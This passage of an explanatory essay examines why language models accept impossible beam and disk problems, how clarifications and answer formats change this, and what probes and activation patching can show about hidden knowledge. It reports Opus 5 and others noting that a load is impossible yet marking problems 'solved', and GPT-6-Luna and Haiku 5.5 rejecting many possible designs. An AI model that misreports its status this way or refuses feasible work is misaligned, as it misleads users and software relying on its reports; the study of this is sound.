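The other unstated assumption was that the data were exact. Someone who treats the numbers as rounded could reasonably accept a load 0.3% above the limit. Yang and Wang calculated that rounding in the inputs could account for every beam violation of 3% or less. Fable 5.1 seemed to allow such a tolerance in one set of beams, where it rejected none of the six that were 0.03% beyond the limit but all six that were 0.1% beyond it.

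These errors may therefore have an innocent explanation. People usually assume that a question has an answer and choose the reading that gives one. In the example above, Sonnet 5.5 wrote that it had used the larger plastic moment because that made the stated load consistent. Opus 5 did the same in 11 of the 19 impossible beams it accepted. It could evidently apply the standard rule, because it used the weaker section in all 19 possible beams where the choice affected the answer, and switched to the stronger one only when this made an impossible problem solvable.

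Six of the 20 impossible beams were at least 10% beyond the limit and impossible with either section. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected one of the six, and Opus 4.8 rejected none. Opus 5 accepted the other five even though it stated each time that the load was too high. The unstated rule can't explain these errors, though six beams are a small sample.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Yang and Wang next added only the rule about the weaker section. They wrote down in advance how they would interpret the results for the other 14 impossible beams, which would have been possible with the stronger section. If a model rejected at most 4, its errors would count as persisting despite the clarification. If it rejected at least 10, the errors would count as having depended on the missing rule. Rejecting 5 to 9 would count as a partial effect.

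Opus 5 rejected 2 of the 14 and 2 of the 6 that were impossible either way. Without thresholds, someone could have described the change from 1 of 20 to 4 of 20 as a fourfold improvement or as a failure, depending on what they hoped to find. Fixing the thresholds removes that choice but leaves others. Yang and Wang planned each follow-up after seeing earlier results, so they don't call their procedure preregistration.

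The versions with and without the rule also ran on different days, which weakens this comparison. For the main test, Yang and Wang ran both versions of the same 40 beams side by side. The clarified version stated the rule about the weaker section and said that all the data were exact. They would conclude that clarifying the question had solved the problem if a model rejected at least 14 of the 20 impossible beams in the clarified version, at most 6 in the original, and at most 2 of the 20 possible beams. They would conclude that the errors persisted if it rejected at most 6 of the impossible beams in the clarified version.

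Opus 5's rejections rose from 0 to 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 1 to 3. Neither model rejected a possible beam. Under the rule, both models' errors count as persisting, although Opus 5 was only two rejections short of a partial effect.

### What five changes can show

The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired results, considers only the beams on which the outcome changed. For Opus 5, five beams changed from accepted to rejected and none changed the other way. If the clarification had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance that all five go the same way, whichever way that is, is

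P = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 2/32 = 0.0625

Five changes can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, because even if all five are in the same direction, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Six changes in the same direction would give 2/64, or 0.031.

The exact test may also be too strict. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-P" version because the exact test is overly conservative in small samples. The mid-P version counts only half the probability of the observed result, which here lowers P to 0.031. The same five changes are therefore significant under the mid-P test but not under the exact test.

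For Gemini 3.8 Flash, three beams changed to rejected and one changed back. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 2 × (1 + 4)/16 = 0.625, so there is no good evidence of any effect.

P concerns only whether the clarification helped at all, but the number of errors it left behind matters more here. Opus 5 rejected 25% of the clarified beams (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). The true rate could therefore be well above the threshold of 6 in 20, but the clarification is unlikely to correct most of this model's errors on similar beams.

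The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. In three other runs with the original text and prompt, Opus 5 rejected 1, 2 and 3 of the same 20 beams, so the comparison happened to use its lowest result as the baseline.

If the missing rule had caused the errors, the gains should have come mainly from the 14 beams that the stronger section would have made possible. But only 2 of those improved, compared with 3 of the 6 that were impossible either way. Rounding could not have made those six possible either. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain this pattern. Alternatively, a sentence about plastic hinges may have drawn Opus 5's attention to collapse. The experiment had no control text of the same length to test this.

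### The right reading and the wrong status

The clarification did do what it was meant to do, even though most of the errors remained.

| Opus 5's answers to the 20 impossible beams | Original text | Both assumptions stated |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0 | 5 |
| Accepted, using the stronger section | 11 | 0 |
| Accepted, using the weaker section | 8 | 15 |
| Accepted, fits either section | 1 | 0 |
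| Accepted, but states that the load is impossible | 9 | 13 |

After the clarification, all 15 accepted answers used the intended section, so the alternative reading could no longer explain the errors. Poor understanding of the limit is also a bad explanation for the 13 answers in which Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded it. These 13 answers fit only the last of the four explanations set out at the start, that the model noticed the problem and reported something else.

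In these cases, Opus 5 often answered a related question instead. For the beam loaded 30% beyond the collapse limit, it wrote that the load exceeded the limit, gave the moment that would remain after loading the beam only to the point of collapse, and marked the problem as solved. This reply is from an earlier run with the original text, but the beam was one of the six that are impossible with either section.

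In an earlier study, Yang and Wang found the same behavior in other problems. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those 12 cases, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and reported "solved". For example, one problem included a gauge reading that contradicted the rest of the data. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction and solved the problem without the reading.

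An engineer who read the whole reply might find this helpful, but software that reads only the status would pass on a result for a design that can't exist. In the earlier study, five of the 11 replies mentioned the correction only in the main text, not in the field for giving a reason.

Training may reduce this kind of error without removing it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* reports that reinforcement learning made models better at detecting missing information and at declining to answer, but they still declined less often than they detected that information was missing.

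### Asking only whether a design is possible

Gemini 3.8 Flash's errors look different. It accepted seven clarified beams, and none of those answers included a statement that the load was impossible. The model may have inferred this without writing it down, or it may never have compared the load with the limit.

To test whether the models could make this judgment at all, Yang and Wang wrote 40 new beam problems and 40 new disk problems, half of them impossible. They stated in every problem that the data were exact, and in the beam problems they also stated the rule about the weaker section. In one version, they asked only whether the beam could carry the stated load, or the disk could reach the stated speed, without failing.

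Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was given only the beam designs, rejected all 20 impossible ones. Neither model rejected a possible design. The right answer varied from design to design, unlike in the yes/no questions in RUMS, so a general tendency to find fault can't explain the scores.

When asked for full answers with a single status on the same problems, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 6 of 20. Each model had rejected every one of these when asked only about feasibility. The difference was clearest for the ten beams 0.03% or 0.1% beyond the limit, where Opus 5 rejected none in full answers and all ten when asked only about feasibility.

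As with other direct questions, this does not show that either model made the judgment while writing a full answer. However, Opus 5's replies show that it usually had the relevant number. In 15 of the 21 designs it accepted, it stated the violation or at least printed a limit below the given load or speed. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not print the limit in any of the designs it accepted, so a missed check is a plausible explanation for its errors.

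GPT-6-Luna had the opposite problem with the disks. In its full answers, it rejected at least half of the possible cases, often citing difficulty. When asked only whether a case was possible, it wrongly rejected none but failed to recognize 6 of the 20 impossible cases.

In another version, Yang and Wang added the exact limit and stated whether the given load or speed was above or below it. With only one such statement, the three models rejected 79 of 80 impossible designs. This is an extreme case of leakage, because the added text gives the model the result of the comparison.

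### An unclear rule for declining

The instructions for answering had a third gap. The original prompt told models to choose "cannot solve" if they could not give a valid answer, but it didn't cover the case where three quantities had valid answers and the fourth did not. A model could reasonably have reported "solved" because most of the problem was solvable.

Yang and Wang changed the condition to "If any requested quantity has no valid value". On the original beams, without the other clarifications, this raised Opus 5's rejections from 3 to 10 of 20. All seven answers that changed became rejections (P = 2/2⁷ = 0.016). When each quantity had its own status, Opus 5 rejected 14, each time declining only the impossible quantity and answering the other three correctly.

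So some of the errors did depend on something unstated about how to report the result, not about the physics of the beam. This doesn't explain all of the errors, because Opus 5 still accepted six beams when it could decline the fourth quantity by itself, and in five of those it stated the violation.

Yang and Wang also tested whether Opus 5 was accepting impossible problems in order to keep its valid answers. If so, it should have rejected fewer beams when there were more valid answers to lose. They asked for the impossible quantity alone, with one other and with three others, and rejections rose from 14 to 16 to 18 of 20. They also expected separate statuses to correct few of the disk errors, because rejecting an impossible disk sacrifices only one valid answer, but the statuses corrected four of five.

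Another change gave models one point for a correct answer, took away nine for a wrong one and gave zero for declining. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile only when

p − 9(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.9

With this rule, Opus 5 rejected all 18 impossible disks instead of 9, without rejecting any possible ones. On the beams, it improved only from 1 to 7 of 20. Haiku 5.5 became too cautious and rejected 16 of the 20 possible beams.

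### Why the new beams did better

Opus 5 rejected many more of the new beams in the test with zero, one or three valid answers. These problems stated both assumptions, but other things had also changed, so the clarification may not explain the increase.

| Beams | Assumptions stated? | Rule for declining | Distance beyond the limit | Rejected by Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Original | 0.3% to 30% | 0 of 20 |
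| Original | Yes | Original | 0.3% to 30% | 5 of 20 |
| Original | No | Reworded | 0.3% to 30% | 10 of 20 |
| First new set, all four quantities | Yes | Reworded | 10% or 30% | 18 of 20 |
| Second new set | Yes | Reworded | 0.03% or 0.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Second new set | Yes | Reworded | 10% or 30% | 8 of 10 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of stating the assumptions. The first new set also used the reworded rule and had no small violations, while 12 of the 20 original beams exceeded the limit by 3% or less. The designs also differed, with 15 of the 20 new beams impossible with either section, compared with 6 of the originals.

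The size of the violation can matter a lot. In the second new set, with the same clarifications and rule, Opus 5 rejected most of the beams far beyond the limit and none of those just past it.

Yang and Wang write that the gains from rewording the rule or changing the answer format did not carry over consistently to new designs. Their evidence for this covers only the answer format. Giving each quantity its own status raised Opus 5's rejections on the second set of beams from 8 to 12 of 20 but lowered them on the new disks from 11 to 8. They never tried the original rule on the new designs, so the effect of rewording it there is unknown. They also didn't test the clarified text and the reworded rule together on the original beams. That test would show how many errors remain when both the physics and the instructions are clear.

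### Unanswered calls and other limits

The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash depends heavily on calls that ended without an answer. It failed to answer 9 of the 20 impossible beams in the original version and 10 in the clarified version, but only one possible beam. Yang and Wang counted all the unanswered impossible beams as errors. Gemini rejected 3 of the 10 clarified impossible beams that it did answer. If it had also rejected the 10 it left unanswered, its total would have been 13 of 20, a partial effect under their rule.

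Most of these failures may have little to do with the physics. The prompt told the model not to use tools, but the program that ran it could not switch them off, and it recorded an attempt to use one in 19 of the 20 unanswered calls. But nearly all of the failures involved impossible beams, perhaps because the model kept working on a problem it could not solve. An unanswered call is at least less dangerous to a user than a wrong "solved".

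The main test covered only two models and one kind of problem, and both models have newer versions or rivals that rejected nearly every impossible beam without clarification. The models may also have changed during the study. With the same disks and prompt, Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 on one occasion and 13 of 18 nine days later. The comparisons run side by side are therefore more trustworthy than the others.

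A text-matching program determined which replies to count as stating that a load was impossible, including the 13 from the main test. Yang and Wang checked the program by having GPT-6.1-Sol read a sample of replies from the earlier runs. GPT-6.1-Sol also classified all 38 sampled replies in this category as stating a violation, but in six of them it took a different number as the model's limit. This result fell just short of the standard Yang and Wang had set for confirming the program's labels. No person checked the labels, and no engineer outside the team reviewed the problems for other unstated assumptions.

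## Evidence from inside the model

Opus 5 often wrote that a beam was overloaded before marking the problem as solved, which shows that it had identified the overload. Most wrong answers contain no such evidence. A model that recommends walking and mentions only the short distance may never have represented the fact that the car has to be there, or it may have represented this fact without any effect on the answer. If the model's parameters are public, researchers can look in its internal calculations for evidence of which occurred.

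Li, Krishnan and Padman did this for two models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They concluded that missing a hidden constraint is "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem", meaning that the model represents the constraint but doesn't pass it on to the decision. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports.

### Probes and patches

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and updates the list in a series of layers. Each layer can add information from earlier tokens to a token's list. The list for the last token determines what the model writes next.

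A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations. To look for a hidden constraint, they label many questions according to whether the constraint applies, then find weights that separate the two groups. For a new question with activations h₁ to hₙ, the probe calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

and predicts that the constraint applies if the score is above zero. Success on new questions shows that the activations contain something that differs between the groups. That something may not be the constraint, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that later layers may never use it.

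*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save the activations at one layer and token of the Eiffel Tower run and copy them into the Colosseum run. If the model now writes "Paris", those activations were enough to change the answer.

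In principle, probing and patching can distinguish a model that doesn't represent the constraint from one that represents it but doesn't use it. A probe should fail on the first and succeed on the second, and patching can show whether what the probe found affects the answer.

### Four conditions

Li, Krishnan and Padman trained probes on the activations of each prompt's last token to distinguish 100 original questions from versions with the constraint removed. They put all versions of a scenario in the same set, either training or test, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a scenario from training. For the patches, they copied the last token's activations from the version that states the constraint into the other two. They set a threshold in advance for each of four conditions.

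| Condition | Threshold | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: the probe tells the two versions apart | Accuracy above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry: the probe is about equally accurate on both versions | Gap of at most 5 points | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Routing: the probe's score rises with the model's preference for the right answer | Correlation of 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
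| Repair, original question: the patch favors the right answer | Shift of more than 1 nat | +6.38 nats | −0.07 nats |
| Repair, constraint removed: the patch changes little | Shift of at most 1 nat either way | −0.84 nats | +0.03 nats |

A *nat* is a unit for differences between natural logarithms, such as the walk-or-drive score in the distance test. The preference here is the same kind of score, comparing the right answer with the tempting one. Each additional nat multiplies the odds of the right answer by e (about 2.72), so a shift of 6.38 nats multiplies them by about 590, and a shift of −0.07 nats lowers them by about 7%.

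The paper defines a model as having a bottleneck if it meets every condition except routing. Qwen3-14B fits this definition, but GPT-OSS-20B doesn't because the patch failed to repair its answers. The paper still calls GPT-OSS-20B the "textbook routing failure".

### What the probe detected

The probe's labels record which version of a question the model received, not whether the model inferred the constraint. Li, Krishnan and Padman took their scenarios from HOB, whose pairs are loosely matched. When Li and colleagues checked 100 of those pairs against the standard they used for CORE-100, only four passed. A probe could therefore distinguish the road-trip question from the gift-card question without detecting anything about where the car has to be.

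The probe's accuracy at each layer fits this explanation better for GPT-OSS-20B than for Qwen3-14B. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was already 87.5% accurate at layer 4 and never exceeded 88.0% at later layers, so nearly everything it detected was available early, as we would expect of a difference in wording. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 81.5% at layer 4 to 94.5% at layer 27, so later processing added something the probe could detect, though not necessarily the constraint.

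The symmetry condition doesn't rule out a probe that responds only to wording, because such a probe can also be equally accurate on both versions. A better check is to measure how well the questions can be told apart without the model's activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared its probes with a classifier that used only the text, and with probes trained on shuffled labels. Shuffled labels test whether a probe is flexible enough to learn a task by itself, a separate concern that Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Li, Krishnan and Padman report neither comparison.

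*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how much such checks matter. The researchers asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether conclusions followed from a set of premises. A probe of the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It still scored 0.82 without the premises, so how the conclusions sounded accounted for much of its success. When the researchers instead made the invalid conclusions by swapping who did what while keeping the same words, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, which is much better evidence that the activations reflected the logic.

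The car wash question allows a similar test. "My car is at home and my bike is at the car wash" and "My bike is at home and my car is at the car wash" contain the same words, but only the first requires the user to drive the car there.

### Whether the constraint affects the decision

The routing condition has a more basic problem, because a model that used the constraint perfectly could fail it. For such a model, the probe's score should be high for the couch and low for the lamp, but the model's preference for the right answer should be strong for both, since the right answer changes from not carrying to carrying. The correlation between score and preference could then be close to zero across the two versions. Li, Krishnan and Padman do not specify whether they combined the versions, but the averages in their patching results suggest that they scored each version by its own right answer.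 Measuring the preference for the constraint-respecting option instead would avoid the problem.

Li and colleagues' distance test gives more direct evidence that the purpose of the trip influenced the decision in both models, even where it didn't change the answer. Switching the destination from the coffee shop to the car wash reduced the preference for walking by an average of 7.1 nats in Qwen3-14B and 2.0 nats in GPT-OSS-20B.

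### What the patch carried

The repair result for Qwen3-14B is weaker evidence that the model had unused knowledge than it appears. The copied activations came from a question that stated the constraint, so they could carry information from the added sentence. This is the same leakage problem as in the text, but inside the model. The patch shows that Qwen3-14B can use the constraint when given it. Its written answers had already shown this, since accuracy rose from 76.2% to 94.4% when the question stated the constraint. Neither result shows that the same information was present in the original run.

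The average shift also doesn't show how many wrong answers the patch corrected. Li, Krishnan and Padman patched all 100 original questions, including those the model already got right, and the model favored the right answer by an average of 1.40 nats before patching. Some of the increase may have come from the model becoming more certain of answers it already had right. In Li and colleagues' test of the car wash question, Qwen3-14B preferred walking by an average of 12.0 nats. If the two measurements are comparable, a shift of 6.4 nats would leave "walk" about 270 times as probable as "drive".

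The constraint-removed questions provide the best evidence that the patch had a specific effect. If the patch had simply carried a preference for caution, it should have pushed the answers to those questions strongly in the wrong direction. They moved that way by only 0.84 nats on average, although this shift was close to the limit and halved the model's preference for the right answer.

Other controls would help. According to the paper, its appendix covers patches with shuffled donors and patches at other layers and positions, but the appendix reports no results for either. A shuffled donor would supply activations from an unrelated question, such as one about a closed store. If these helped with the couch question as much as the matching activations did, the effect would not depend on the couch's weight. Patching in activations from the control-text version would show how much of the effect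 comes from adding any sentence at all.

### Why one failed patch proves little

GPT-OSS-20B can also use the constraint when the question states it, which raises its accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%. The failed patch therefore doesn't mean that the constraint can't influence its answers. *PatchLens* explains that when a patch changes nothing, the relevant information may be somewhere else. Li, Krishnan and Padman patched only the last token at layer 20, although the probe was equally accurate at layer 7, and they acknowledge that patching several layers might succeed.

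In one study of ordinary reasoning problems, a researcher who tried only a single patch would usually have found nothing. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had two models reason step by step and saved their activations at each token. They then copied one token's activations at a time into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. On average, only 17% of the copies led to the right answer in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

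Mehrafarin and Konstas also combined the activations that worked and those that didn't into a separate adjustment for each question. This raised LLaMA's accuracy on immediate answers from 46% to 85%, while one average adjustment per task left it at 46%. But they used the answer key to decide which activations had worked, so the adjustment for a yes-or-no question might contain little more than the correct answer, and the 85% doesn't measure what the model knew.

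The measurement may also have missed GPT-OSS-20B's decision. The model normally reasons before it answers, so the first word after the prompt is usually not its answer. Before patching, its average preference for the right answer on constraint-removed questions was only 0.05 nats, or almost even odds, yet 86.8% of its written answers to them were correct. The distance test avoided this problem by fixing how the answer began, but Li, Krishnan and Padman do not describe such a step.

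### Knowledge in the output probabilities

Information can affect the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers without changing the answer it gives, and researchers can sometimes detect this without a probe. In the logic test, Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, half of them wrongly. Villuri and colleagues compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". "YES" was always more probable, but the margin was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. This margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.89. Requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. They set the cutoff using arguments with a different logical structure from the ones they tested.

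Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was therefore already in the output, but a badly placed cutoff obscured it. The method can also find nothing, as it did when the same model had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid. The margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance.

Qwen3-14B's car wash answers could have a similar explanation. At 10 meters, it preferred walking by 17.8 nats for the coffee shop and 11.8 for the car wash, so a cutoff anywhere between these numbers would give the right answer to both. If so, the model represents the difference between the errands and uses it, but starts with too strong a preference for walking. Two errands are too few to establish this, but comparing preferences across errands requires only output probabilities, so it makes sense to try that before using a probe to look for hidden knowledge.

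### Detecting an error and correcting it

Larger gaps between probe results and answers need the same scrutiny. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, 144 of which involved a hazard. The model flagged 65 of these (45%), while a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.98. They describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and action.

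That subtraction compares two different measures, and both need adjusting. A better program for interpreting the model's replies raised the 45% to 73%. The cases also came from two sources. Physicians wrote half of them, and 132 of those 200 were hazardous, compared with 12 of the 200 real patient messages. A classifier that recognized only the source would score 0.83:

½ × (1 + 132/144 − 68/256) = 0.83

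Here 132/144 is the share of hazardous cases that physicians wrote, and 68/256 is the share of harmless ones.

Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by changing the model's activations. Pushing the activations toward the pattern found in correctly flagged cases fixed 6 of the 79 missed hazards at standard strength, but made the model miss 6 that it had caught. Their best method fixed 19 and caused 4 new misses. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal in Gemma for whether earlier gains and losses were final, but changing it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes often worked reasonably well on Qwen3-14B, but the directions they identified had only weak control over its predictions.

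These results support distinguishing information that a probe can detect from information that controls an answer. They don't show that either model in the car wash research had worked out the constraint. Li and colleagues call it "a natural next step" to repeat the probes and patches on CORE-100's closely matched pairs, which would at least remove most of the differences in wording.

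## What recovery does and does not establish

Few testers can look inside a model, so most conclusions about why it gave a wrong answer depend on comparing its answers before and after a clarification.

### From a right answer to an explanation

People who draw a conclusion from recovery usually reason like this:

1. The model answered "walk" to the original question.
2. The tester added "My car is in the driveway at home," and the model answered "drive".
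3. So the model could already infer that the car has to go to the car wash.
4. So it answered "walk" only because it had assumed that the car was there.

The first two statements are observations. The conclusions drawn from them need three further premises.

One premise is that the model assumed the car was at the car wash, which is Henle's thesis applied to a machine. Recovery alone can't support this, because a model that had assumed nothing about the car might also change its answer when a new sentence draws attention to the car. The original answers are better evidence, and most of the failures Jo sorted dealt only with the distance. A tester can also add "My car is already at the car wash" and see what reasons the model now gives for walking. If it writes that the car is already there, but wrote nothing similar before, it probably hadn't assumed this the first time. This is weak evidence,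 though, since a model may leave an assumption unstated, as people do.

The argument also requires the added sentence to leave the inference to the model. GPT-4 scored 90% on the transparent container, but with text that stated what Anna knew. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a case that meets this requirement. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to infer that B is A. For example, they can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent. When the prompt includes the facts, models reverse them without difficulty. Because the prompt doesn't supply the reversal, this recovery shows that the models can reverse a relation and that the problem lies in how training stores facts. It doesn't show that they had assumed something different, so a model can have the ability even if the rest of the argument is false.

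Finally, the model has to be able to use the concept on other questions, and success on one may not carry over. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models have correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it in ways that no person who knew the definition would. GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A tester can check this premise by asking new questions with the same kind of hidden constraint and no clarification, such as Tang's question about getting a boat to a repair dock. If the model went wrong only because it misread the car wash question, it should do well on questions that don't allow the same misreading.

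### From a wrong answer to a missing concept

Conversely, a model that still answers "walk" after the tester has said where the car is may have the concept and be wrong for another reason.

The model may have ignored the added sentence. If the answer doesn't mention the driveway, the tester can give the model the same text in a new conversation and ask only where the car is. A wrong answer would show a problem with reading the question, but would be little evidence of the model's knowledge of car washes.

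A second step may also be missing. Even if the question states that the car is at home, the model still has to infer that it must be at the car wash. If the model recovers only when the text states this requirement, it can act on the requirement but didn't infer it from the car's location. The tester may have overlooked another gap in the question, as Yang and Wang did at first with their beams.

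The third possibility is a reporting habit. Opus 5 often wrote that a beam was overloaded and still marked the problem as solved, which a missing concept can't explain.

### A numerical example

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a recovery should change someone's mind. Suppose there are only two explanations for "walk". Either the model merely assumed otherwise (A), or it lacks the inference but can follow a hint (L). Before the test, each has a probability of 0.5. The tester adds "The car has to be at the car wash for me to wash it." Suppose the chance of recovery (R) is 0.9 under A and 0.6 under L. These numbers are invented. After a recovery, the probability of A is

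P(A | R) = P(R | A) P(A) / [P(R | A) P(A) + P(R | L) P(L)]

= (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5)

= 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

The recovery raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.6, because a model that lacked the inference would often have recovered too.

"My car is in the driveway at home" reveals less. It might lower the chance of recovery slightly under A, to 0.8, but much more under L, to 0.2. A recovery would then raise the probability of A to 0.8. The table also includes a sentence that almost reveals the answer.

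| Added sentence | Chance of recovery under A | Chance of recovery under L | Probability of A after recovery | Probability of A after no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My car is in the driveway at home." | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "The car has to be at the car wash for me to wash it." | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| "If I walk, the car will stay at home unwashed." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

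The clarifying sentence that reveals the most about the answer corrects the most wrong answers, but a recovery after it provides almost no evidence about whether the original error came from an unstated assumption or a reasoning gap. Only a failure to recover would be informative, and such failures would be rare.

The starting probability also matters. If the model's original answers mentioned only the distance, a tester might give A a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Recovery after the driveway sentence would then raise it to 0.31, and recovery after the stated requirement to 0.14.

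Two explanations are also too few. The model may have had the knowledge and not applied it, without assuming anything about where the car was. Suppose this third explanation also gives a 0.9 chance of recovery when the text states the requirement, and all three start with equal probabilities. After a recovery, the probability of A is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6) = 0.375

The probability that the model had assumed otherwise is barely higher than the original 0.333. The probability that it could make the inference, with or without a different assumption, rises from 0.667 to 0.75. Neither change is large, and this recovery is very weak evidence that the model had assumed otherwise.

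Repeating the clarified question doesn't solve the problem. With the original two explanations, each recovery after the requirement is stated multiplies the odds in favor of A by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Ten recoveries would raise the odds to 58 to 1 if the runs were independent tests, but a model that can use the stated requirement once can probably use it every time. Repeated runs show how reliably the model uses the requirement, but not whether it needed the requirement to supply the inference.

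### Whether an ability that needs prompting counts

Even if a model reliably gives the right answer once the question includes a neutral fact, people can still disagree about whether it has the ability that the original question tested.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues for "species-fair" tests, which allow for the test-taker's practical limits. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. But when researchers showed them puppet shows, the infants looked longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they did expect objects to fall and had poor control of their hands. The puppet shows avoided this limit without giving the infants any information about gravity.

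A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak English because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. After such a test, Firestone considers it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone applies the same approach to programs that classify images. Some label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance. By contrast, nine image classifiers stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, even after training on such problems. Firestone takes this to be a deeper difference between people and programs.

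Another of Firestone's examples is less convincing. Many image classifiers label a cat with elephant skin an elephant. After researchers trained classifiers on images in which only shape was informative, the classifiers labeled it a cat. Firestone concludes that the classifiers could have used shape all along. But the training changed them, so their later success shows only that programs of this kind can learn to use shape. Clarifying a question leaves the model itself unchanged, though a clarification that supplies the inference is open to a similar objection.

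Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and they use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that failure always means the capacity is missing. Besides extra task demands, they discuss two other causes of failure:

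- *Too little computation.* A model had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It preferred "jars" at first but switched to "glow sticks" when it could repeat its internal calculations more times. The text stayed the same, so the improvement could not have come from leakage.
- *Interference.* A small network trained on a form of arithmetic can develop a general method while memorized answers still disrupt its results on new problems.

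Millière and Rathkopf treat a demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. This rule is useful, but it also supports the other side of the dispute, because working out what a vague question means is a separate demand in an arithmetic test but much of what a common-sense test is meant to measure. People leave out most of what they take for granted when they speak, and a user who knew to add that the car has to be at the car wash wouldn't need to ask the question.

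One reply is that people get help too. In research on sentences with several nested clauses, people appeared to outperform language models, but they had received instructions, practice and feedback. Millière and Rathkopf describe models doing as well as people or better once the prompt included a few examples. Unequal help is a good objection to that comparison, but it doesn't apply to Wunderlich's car wash poll, where people had no more help than the models.

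### The exchange over GPT-3

The same dispute arose in 2020 over GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that continued whatever text a user gave it. Gwern Branwen wrote in *GPT 3* that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." On this view, a model may fail because the prompt was bad, so the question is whether any prompt works. Branwen compares this to an IQ test, which is hard to score well on by accident but easy to fail on purpose.

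The comparison works for open-ended answers but not for a choice between two options, which a model can get right by guessing. Searching for a prompt that works makes this worse. In a remark quoted in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), Branwen reported eventually finding a successful prompt and settings for the overwhelming majority of failures. If a model guessed between two options each time, the chance that at least one of five prompts would produce the right answer is

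1 − (1/2)⁵ = 0.97

The search must also exclude prompts that supply the answer. Even then, Larsen's objection to claims about children's hidden abilities applies, because there is always another prompt to try. Millière and Rathkopf more cautiously treat both successes and failures as evidence, which later results can overturn.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis took the opposite view in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. In one of their tests of physical reasoning, someone wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 suggested removing the door, cutting it in half with a table saw, and removing the top half. In another test, someone with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

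Marcus and Davis acknowledged that GPT-3 could recover. When they turned the juice story into a question about whether mixtures were dangerous and offered two answers, it chose "This is a safe mixture." They did not accept this as evidence that GPT-3 had the knowledge, because nobody could tell in advance which wording would work. They thought it had learned how words go together without learning about the world those words describe.

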